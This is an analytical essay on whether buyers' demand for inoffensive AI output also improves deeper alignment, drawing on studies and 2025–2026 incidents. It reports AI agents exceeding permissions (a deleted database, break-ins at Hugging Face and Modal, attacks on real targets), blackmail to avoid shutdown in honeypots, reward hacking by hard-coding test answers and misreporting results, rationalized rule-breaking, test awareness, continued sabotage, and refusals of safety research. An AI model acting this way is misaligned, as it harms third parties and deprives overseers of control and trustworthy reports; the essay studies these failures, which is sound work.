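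A second experiment casts doubt on the idea that the training simply serves corporate buyers. Park asked the two Llama versions to rank the interests of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Without the later training, Llama put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8%. With it, the figures were 28% and 42%. Companies that sell to the public might welcome an assistant that favors customers, but the experiment offers no evidence that they asked for one.

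### The same question on the web and through the API

If corporate buyers were the main source of caution, we might expect the API, the service sold to them, to be more careful than the public website. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Dual Standards*. They wrote 100 sensitive questions and statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive topics such as violence and drugs. During one week in October 2025, they sent each one, preceded by the same short instruction, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website, for 400 responses in total.

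Two of the researchers, working together, then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted, censored or cautious. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judges found one answer more moderated. In the rest, they found both equally moderated or neither moderated, except for a few pairs that the human judges couldn't settle.

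| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All three judges found more caution on the web, but they disagreed about how much more. When they judged which answer in a pair was more moderated, Cohen's kappa between any two judges ranged from 0.04 to 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude and the humans reached the same verdict on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

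The gaps are tiny in the human count and not much more reliable in GPT-4o's. If neither version of Gemini were more cautious, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight. For ChatGPT's 18 to 13, the chance is nearly one in two. Only the gaps in Claude's count are far too large to be chance, and they may partly reflect how Claude judges. The AI judges saw a label with each answer, and if the labels named the website and the API, they could have influenced the verdicts.

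Lipphardt and colleagues also ran a classifier that labeled each answer individually as moderated or not. The results supported the overall pattern, with 82% of web answers labeled moderated, compared with 58% of API answers. But ChatGPT accounted for the whole difference, with 86% of its web answers labeled moderated and 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, the share was higher for API answers (89%) than for web answers (78%).

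The researchers suggest that companies filter public websites more because those are more visible and riskier to their reputations. Some of the results fit this explanation. By GPT-4o's judgment, Gemini's web version was seven times as likely as its API to be the more moderated one on sexuality, and twice as likely on politics. But GPT-4o found no difference on hate speech, which can embarrass a company as badly as any other topic in the study. The researchers couldn't see inside either system, and the differences may have a more ordinary cause. ChatGPT at that time switched automatically between versions of GPT-5, so its website and API may not always have run the same model.

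Even a small gap in this direction counts against the claim that business customers drive caution. It fits better with developers' fear for their own reputations. OpenAI deploys the model itself on its website, so a screenshot of a vile answer from there carries OpenAI's brand.

However, the study tested an API default, not a finished corporate product. The researchers told the model only that it was an expert at responding to statements. No company would offer the model to customers without writing its own system prompt, and a nervous one would also add guardrails. A bank's assistant could easily be more cautious than the ChatGPT website, even if the bank started from a looser model. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that the developer builds in the caution buyers want, but it doesn't measure how much caution buyers add themselves.

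### A bank and a crime writer on one model

Suppose a bank and a company that makes software for crime novelists buy access to the same model. A bank customer and a novelist both type "Describe how a teller could rob a dead customer's account and silence the colleague who notices."

| Layer | The bank's support assistant | The crime-fiction tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model can write violent fiction but refuses to help make weapons of mass destruction | The same |
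| Usage rules | The bank accepts the developer's terms | The same |
| Default filters | The bank tightens the violence setting | The company loosens it so that murder scenes get through |
| System prompt | Discuss only accounts, cards and payments | Write for adults, and allow violence and swearing |
| Added guardrails | Block any interest rate that isn't in the bank's own list | Block stories that accuse real people of crimes |
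| Reply | Says that it can't help with this and gives the fraud department's number | Writes the scene |

The two companies get opposite replies, and neither needs the developer to change the model. More caution in training would help the bank but make the model less useful to the novelists, and the fiction company might buy from someone else. A developer that wants both customers has a reason to keep training permissive on such topics and to give each company good controls.

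Filters also reduce what the bank would pay for a more cautious model. Suppose its assistant handles two million conversations a year and the model writes an embarrassing reply in one of every 10,000, or 200 a year. A filter that catches 95% of these lets 10 through. If the developer then halves the model's error rate through training, and the filter still catches the same share, 5 fewer get through. Without the filter, the same training would have prevented 100, or 20 times as many.

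Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer it has filed a complaint when it hasn't, and the fiction tool reports that it has checked a whole manuscript for contradictions after skipping the last ten chapters. Both companies would want a model that doesn't do this, so the developer faces no conflict between its customers. But neither company has a setting that makes the model more honest. A system prompt can include an instruction to report truthfully, and a guardrail can check for a complaint number, but only where the company has foreseen the particular lie. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a related reason for the October revision, which is that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The bank can add its own filter for bad language, but for honesty in cases it hasn't foreseen,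 it depends on how the developer trained the model.

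## Whether training for cautious content also improves deeper alignment

The bank's fear of bad language might indirectly help it get a more honest assistant, because a model trained to be careful about what it writes may also become careful about what it does. But the training might change only the wording, or even make the model's conduct worse. In the two-task model, κ is negative if caution improves conduct, zero if it has no effect and positive if it makes conduct worse.

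The closest experiments concern refusals of harmful requests, such as those for patients' records, rather than avoidance of rude or silly remarks. A model that has learned to avoid serious harm seems more likely to act well than one that has learned only good manners. If anything, then, these experiments should overstate the benefits of training for brand safety alone.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

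An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, for example to look up a patient or wire money. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in text also refrain from making the tool call. They gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools in six regulated fields and tried to talk them into forbidden actions. All six sometimes made the forbidden call but refused in their final answer. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it was querying and exporting clinical data, so a manager who read only the reply would have approved of it.

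Such contradictions still occurred when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized, but they were uncommon, happening 219 times in roughly 4,500 hostile runs. The standard was also strict, since in most of the fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data, but the models attempted just as many.

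In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five models that anyone can download. They gave each model 384 harmful requests in finance, health care, education and law, once as plain chat and once in a version with tools. The last column of the table is calculated from the totals they report.

| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls on requests it didn't refuse in chat |
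|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 47.8% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24.1% |

A refusal in chat is some evidence that a model will act safely, but for Qwen it is very weak evidence. The results fall between only zeros in the third column, which would mean that refusals carried over completely, and a match between the third and fourth columns, which would mean that refusals were unrelated to conduct. Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

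The comparison has two weaknesses. Unlike the chat versions, the versions with tools pushed the model to act by naming the tool to use. A model may also refuse the most blatant requests in both settings, which would make the columns differ even if training on written refusals had no effect on tool calls.

Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. Whatever produces written refusals therefore has some effect on actions, but not enough to make them safe.

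A more direct test is to train a model on written refusals and see whether its tool calls change. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small pilot that paired 80 harmful requests with refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary answers. For three combinations of model and training recipe, the training also affected harmful tool calls and left the tested harmless behavior intact. Two other models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and another made a string of repeated calls. Each result comes from a single training run, so the pilot shows only that caution in text can sometimes carry over to actions.

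### A model that could recognize the harm

A model may also describe the right conduct accurately and then act otherwise. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project during a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

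Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They stopped the model just before a key step and edited the summary it kept of its work, adding up to 16 corrections indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they either let it continue or asked it about the situation. With about four corrections, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

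When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore reduced attacks far more than information about the harm did.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, the gap was clear in just three models.

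Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this because they lacked access to training details. They also found signs of motivated reasoning, in which a model's reasoning favors the conclusion that lets it finish its task. Mythos 5 often inferred that the target was simulated from facts that didn't show this, such as the presence of a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported that conclusion. They suspect that training which rewards finished tasks encourages such reasoning, though their evidence is indirect.

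### What Claude 4's safety training left out

Anthropic was better placed to investigate the causes of an earlier failure, in which Claude 4 models working as agents in fictional tests from 2025 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. That had been enough when people used the models mostly for chatting. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes many stories about AIs turning on people. In one such test, the model misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

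They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. These scenarios tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
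| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | about 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |
| The same kind of chats, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's constitution | 19% |

The advice chats are the most informative case. They involved no tools, and the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. Yet training on them improved the model's behavior as an agent as much as training on the best honeypot examples did, with about 1/28 as much data. Training in chat can therefore affect what an agent does, provided the answers are good enough. Examples of correct behavior without the reasoning behind it helped much less, even though they closely resembled the test.

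Anthropic's ordinary training in refusing harmful requests also helped somewhat. The model improved on the honeypots during such training in plain chat, and it improved faster when the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The tools weren't useful for the requests, and the requests didn't change. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether training for caution improves deeper alignment, and it showed a modest improvement.

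Training a model too closely on a test can hide misbehavior outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received the broader training. A developer that fixes each embarrassing output as it becomes public could make the same mistake, because each fix may cover little beyond the case customers noticed.

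Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop reward hacking if other training rewarded it. The improvement also didn't end misconduct by agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Explained principles under pressure

The case for training on explained principles is that no set of examples covers every situation, but a model that has learned the reason for a rule can apply that reason to new cases. Anthropic built its 2026 constitution for Claude on this idea, and the results with the advice chats support it. But much of a commercial model's training rewards completing tasks, and some of those rewards may favor breaking the rules.

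In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions with the same five rules. These included avoiding harm, never gaming an evaluation and, as an easy way to check what the model had learned, preferring certain cheeses. One constitution gave no reasons, one told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems.

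The share of such requests that the original model, which had no constitution, answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. The models with constitutions had reached 60% by then, and they had about the same rate as the original after 120 steps. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other requests slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. In a separate coding experiment, the models also learned to reward hack despite their rule against it. Giving reasons in the constitution made little difference.

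The experiment shows that later rewards can override a good lesson, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's approach. The instruction was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on trust, which is an odd reason, and a small model may make poor use of any reason. Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier work by Li and others in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret them as an excuse.

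The constitutions also seem to have made the models better at justifying harmful answers. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. After the coding experiment, automated monitors caught a smaller share of these models' hacks than of the original model's. By the end, the constitutions hadn't made the models safer on the rewritten requests. A developer that trains a model to be careful in conversation and then rewards it for finishing work by any means could get a similar result.

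### Good and bad conduct can both spread

In 2025, researchers found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security holes, could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, attributes the effect to patterns inside the model that correspond to a bad character, especially one the researchers named the "toxic persona". Training on wrong answers in many subjects activated such patterns. A small amount of training on harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, could reverse the misalignment.

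*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open models, linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and adjusting patterns in misaligned models returned those models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the patterns' likely origins and found stories about villains and domination.

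These results give some reason to hope that training for brand safety also improves alignment. If offensive language and deception come partly from the same character, training against one may weaken the other. But the experiments changed the internal pattern itself. If a developer only penalizes rude words, that pattern could remain, and the model could become more polite but still deceive.

The effects of good training can also spread beyond the behavior being trained. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's standard training at OpenAI with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, awareness of risk and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that received the same amount of standard training.

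| What replaced 5% of the training | Result compared with standard training |
|---|---|
| Conversations on twelve subjects, rewarded for good traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests unlike the training |
| Health conversations only, rewarded for good conduct | Better on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health |
| The twelve-subject conversations, rewarded for helpfulness and following instructions | No significant improvement on any of 10 tests |

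Training on health alone raised the model's score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks from 13.6% to 40.0%. Those tasks have little to do with medical advice, so the result strongly suggests a shared cause. The third row matters more for buyers, because companies already pay for helpfulness and obedience to instructions, and rewarding those qualities here brought no measurable improvement in the others.

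The training also made the model refuse more, but this doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers counted only questions that both models answered, the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. They had also designed the conversations so that a flat refusal would not be a good answer. The experiment therefore shows that honesty and good judgment spread to new situations, but it doesn't show whether caution about wording does.

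### Training for the hidden properties directly

The OpenAI experiment also shows that a developer can produce deeper alignment by rewarding the deeper properties directly instead of relying on caution. Training against scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing to pursue its own aim, can work similarly. Khursheed and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schoen and others in which the effects of such training weakened only slightly when the model was later trained to be more capable.

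Evaluation awareness could also make a model appear to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this with 16 tests based on real users' conversations, which should look less artificial. Their model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests. Some of the improvement probably extends to ordinary use, but the 9.1-point average may overstate it.

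The doubt is greater for the models that followed Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver an attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Their lower attack rates may therefore reflect better values or a better ability to recognize tests.

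### What competes with what

In the OpenAI experiment, training for one goal took little away from the other. When the researchers used 5% less of the standard material, the model lost none of the abilities they measured, and its score on a test of realistic software work rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

The training conflicted more clearly with buyers' dislike of refusals, because it raised the refusal rate in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. A developer whose customers complain about each refusal has a reason to use less of this training or to work harder to remove the side effect. Buyers who want fewer refusals could therefore unintentionally hold back deeper alignment.

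Too much caution can also hinder alignment research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. In later tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 refused much less and didn't start any sabotage on their own. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that tracked only refusals would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in continued sabotage.

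Training experiments can't show whether managers take engineers off work on honesty to deal with complaints about rude replies. Evidence of this would have to come from staffing records, budgets or employees' own descriptions of their work.

Within training, the results fit a κ near or slightly below zero better than one well above zero. Refusal training helped Claude somewhat on the honeypots, and none of these experiments found that caution by itself made a model less honest. The excuses in Khursheed's experiment appeared only after the researchers rewarded the model for breaking its rules. These results weaken the claim that buyers' demand for caution crowds out deeper alignment, though none of the experiments trained a model only to sound inoffensive and then measured its honesty.

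The effect on alignment also depends on how a developer meets buyers' demand for cautious content. Teaching the model why an answer would hurt someone may improve its actions as well, while a filter leaves the model unchanged.

There is a stronger case that deeper alignment is neglected, which can do harm even if no developer takes effort away from it. Between earlier models and Claude 4, customers began to use Anthropic's models as agents. The company's chat-based safety training did not get worse, but it no longer covered what the models were doing.

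## What buyers can observe now that models act as agents

The move from chat to agents happened faster than Anthropic's safety training adapted, and it also changed what customers could see. A chatbot gives them only text, while an agent leaves behind code that runs or fails, altered files and a list of commands. A company can check some of these against what it asked for, so buyers may notice some failures of deeper alignment as product defects.

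### Code that passed its tests without solving the problem

The clearest case is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Programmers often write tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right answers, and then ask an agent for code that passes them. Customers found for themselves, and complained, that when 3.7 got stuck, it sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem, a behavior known as reward hacking.

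Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report on safety tests of the next generation of models, gives an example. Researchers asked 3.7 for a function that calculates integrals and deliberately put a wrong answer in one of the four tests. The model wrote a correct function, which failed the faulty test, so it added code that checked for all four test questions and returned the expected answers. It told the user that all tests passed and mentioned the special cases only in a list of the function's features. A manager skimming this summary would have missed the problem that a programmer would have seen in the code.

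Anthropic reported that hard-coding, which means writing expected answers directly into the code, was on average 67% lower in Claude Opus 4 and 69% lower in Claude Sonnet 4 than in Claude Sonnet 3.7. It measured this on difficult coding problems that had honest solutions, on tasks that a hidden fault made impossible, and in two of its training environments. For the impossible tasks, the right response was to tell the user.

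| Setting | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult problems, judged by an automated monitor | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Difficult problems, judged by tests the model couldn't see | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
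| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

A simple average of these rates gives a fall of about 61% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. The higher figure for Opus 4 probably dates from before Anthropic corrected one of its rates from 5% to 19%. The comparison also favors the newer models, because Anthropic chose the difficult problems from those on which 3.7 had tended to cheat. On the impossible tasks, both new models still cheated about half the time unless the user told them not to. Even so, the improvement is large. Customers could now get honest work more often by asking for it, which had not helped with 3.7.

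It is less clear that customers' complaints caused the improvement. Anthropic's automated monitors had found the behavior in training records before 3.7 came out, and the company had partly corrected it. User testing had missed it because it was rare in ordinary use and appeared mostly after several failed attempts. Anthropic might have continued the work even if no customer had complained. But once customers recognized the fault, fixing it also improved the product, and Anthropic could advertise the result. In the two-task model, buyers had begun to pay for one part of *d*, the effort on deeper properties.

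Customers could not easily avoid the problem by switching suppliers. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that tests AI models, describes similar cheating in models from several developers. When METR asked, the models disavowed the cheating and showed that they knew users wouldn't want it. The problem also persisted in later models. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems in 2026, and on 20% when told not to. Both rates were lower than those of all Anthropic's earlier models.

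Engineering teams are the buyers best able to notice such faults, and they also spend the most on AI. An engineer can run the code an agent delivers, but a support manager has no comparable test for whether an assistant filed a customer's complaint. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks American companies' AI spending through payments handled by the finance company Ramp. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October 2026 spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

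### A deleted database

Some failures are obvious. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit that writes and runs software. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly, and the company began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

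The agent went beyond its authorized actions and then gave a false report, and Lemkin discovered both because the missing data was his own. If the agent had changed only a few records, he might have found out much later or never. Replit's remedy would have protected him in either case, as long as the agent was working on the test copy. But the remedy only limits what an agent can reach and doesn't make the model more obedient or honest.

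### The break-ins of 2026

The next year's best-known incidents took place during developers' own tests, so no customer was using the agents. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that in July OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and didn't know about it for several days. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the same models had also entered a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company.

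Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed incidents involving their own models. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their incidents had gone further than they first said (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

These events don't show how often an agent would do such things at a bank or a retailer. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, points out that the tests were very different from ordinary business use, and that some involved deliberately reduced safeguards. The events are better evidence of how hard agents are to observe. OpenAI had built the models and was running the test, but still took days to notice. Most of its customers have fewer specialists and know less about the model, so they would probably take longer.

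### What corporate customers did next

Public reports of companies canceling or rewriting contracts over the break-ins are hard to find. Companies rarely publish contract terms, so some may have changed theirs quietly. There is much more evidence of what advisers recommended, which was mostly that companies rely less on the developer.

Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that companies can't expect AI developers "to police themselves in the way that every organization wants to". Kristin Lowery of Optiv, another security firm, called the incidents a "repeatable risk pattern" and said many organizations have no reliable list of the agents they run, the data those agents can reach or the actions they can take. Both firms sell help with such problems, so they have a reason to stress them. But if Lowery is right, many buyers lack information about their own agents that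 they could already collect.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) gives similar advice on how companies can limit agents' autonomy, contain failures and recover from mistakes. O'Flaherty's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (November 2026) distinguishes what an agent is allowed to do from what it can do.

The most prominent adviser was Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) urged companies to treat models as they treat powerful employees, who may make mistakes or be compromised even if they mean no harm. He advised companies to give each model an identity, limit its privileges and log its activity. "A model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility," he wrote. He also recommended an emergency brake (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency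 brake for AI models that may be compromised*), independent audits and disclosure of failures (Free Press Journal, *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*). He repeated the advice at a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*).

Microsoft sells security software and cloud services that companies could use to follow this advice, but the advice is sensible anyway. Nadella proposed starting with containment while "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", which shows how a well-informed buyer may respond to misaligned models without paying for better ones. Like the bank's filter for embarrassing replies, containment reduces the damage from a badly behaved model, and so reduces what the buyer would pay for a well-behaved one.

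Containment may also have the opposite effect, because it produces records. Suppose a company runs 200,000 agent tasks a month on each of two models. One tries to exceed its permissions once in 2,000 tasks, and the other once in 20,000. Most of these attempts might go unnoticed without controls, but if controls block and log each one, the company sees 100 a month from the first model and 10 from the second. It can then compare the models on a property that used to be close to a credence good. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls did not make models attempt fewer of them, so attempts would still appear in the log.

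However, a company has to want the comparison. If blocked attempts do it no harm, it may not read the log and may simply choose the cheaper model. It has more reason to care if those attempts also leave tasks unfinished.

### Why Anthropic's revenue can't settle the matter

Anthropic's revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while news of the break-ins was spreading. Nobody knows how much the company would have earned without the incidents, so the growth doesn't show whether buyers minded them.

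The growth rate implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 60%, the incidents cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion. If it would have grown by only 30%, Anthropic gained about the same amount, perhaps from companies that trusted OpenAI even less.

Too much else changed in those three months to choose between these possibilities. Mowshowitz blamed a decline in relative model quality. Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was winning over developers, and that the price of Anthropic's Fable 5 and its rules on keeping users' data had put customers off (Sizov, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, "OpenAI is outpacing Anthropic among business users").

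Prices and large customers add further complications. Kharazian found that the average price of a given amount of text dropped 21% in one month in the fall. After such a drop, a developer must sell about 27% more text to earn the same amount. In Ramp's data, about 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, so a few large companies' plans could outweigh the reactions of thousands of others.

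The number of paying customers is a somewhat better measure, because each company counts once. In July, nearly 44% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and nearly 40% paid OpenAI. In October, the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%. The share paying for any AI product also kept rising, and had passed half by September, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

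There was no mass departure among the more than 70,000 American companies in the data, but these companies lean toward technology, and many of the largest corporations use other payment providers. A company that kept paying but took away its agents' access to live systems would also look unchanged in the data. And a buyer who wanted to leave a developer over a break-in had few alternatives, since four of the leading developers had disclosed one.

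A more informative test would compare companies that let agents act on live systems with companies that use the same models only for chat. The break-ins should worry the first group much more. If that group's spending or the permissions it granted fell relative to the second group's after July, the most likely explanation would be that buyers were reacting to the break-ins.

### The model OpenAI held back

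OpenAI did put alignment ahead of a sale in one 2026 decision. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

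Customers' wishes could partly explain this. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts doesn't want one that deceives it or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have expected complaints like those about Claude 3.7, or an accident like Lemkin's. But it was probably not reacting to lost business. In August, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, Ramp's data showed OpenAI growing faster than Anthropic among American businesses.

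Regulators are another possible explanation, since a new break-in by a model that had failed its tests would have been very hard to defend to them. Jain gave the company's own standards as the reason. This is the simplest explanation, and it fits OpenAI's decision a month earlier, in August, to slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

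The three explanations are hard to separate, because a company may adopt strict standards out of concern for customers or regulators as well as from conviction. But the sequence of events suggests that a public failure made managers care more about deeper alignment. In the two-task model, this would be a rise in *m*, the developer's own concern for deeper properties.

Whatever the motive, OpenAI found the faults in internal tests before any customer could have used the model. Without those tests, an accident might have been the first evidence of the faults.

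### Harm to others and rare accidents

Hugging Face had no part in any sale of the models that attacked it in the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). He asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026).

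Delangue's request for records shows how little even a victim can see. Hugging Face could examine its own damaged systems, but OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done elsewhere. OpenAI's corporate customers saw even less, and had little direct reason to look, since the attack hadn't touched their data. If they react to such an event, they do so because they fear they could be next or their own agents could attack someone else.

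Rare failures are also hard to observe because a single company may run too few tasks to see one. Suppose an agent causes a serious accident once in 100,000 tasks, and a company gives it 10,000 tasks a year. The company has about a 90% chance of seeing no accident that year, in which case it will naturally conclude that the agent is safe. A thousand such companies would have about 100 accidents a year between them. Each company can learn the true rate only if the others report their accidents, and Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies seldom do so in their annual filings.

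Developers have a similar difficulty before release. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require the model to act reliably over a long period and avoid detection. The evidence gave less reassurance about a single harmful action, such as deleting a database, which a model could take without being skilled or consistent at sabotage.

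### What remains hidden

Now that models act as agents, buyers can observe some of their deeper properties, but not all. The table sorts these properties by when a reasonably careful buyer would discover a problem.

| When the buyer learns of a fault | Examples | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use | Rude replies and needless refusals; code that passes tests without working; attempts to exceed permissions that the buyer's software blocks | Someone who runs the code and reads the log |
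| Only after an incident | A deleted database; an attack on another company; an invented result that nobody checked until it caused a loss | Records good enough to trace the damage to the agent |
| Never, from the buyer's own evidence | Good behavior that depends on the model's believing someone is watching; a hidden aim on which it hasn't yet acted; subtle faults in work that even experts can't judge | Evidence from someone who can examine the model itself |

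The same property can belong in different rows for different buyers. An engineering team that reviews every change will catch reward hacking in a day, while a small shop that can't read code may learn of it when the website fails. Lemkin learned that an agent had exceeded its instructions only after it deleted his data. A company that had blocked and logged the command would have learned the same thing without losing any data.

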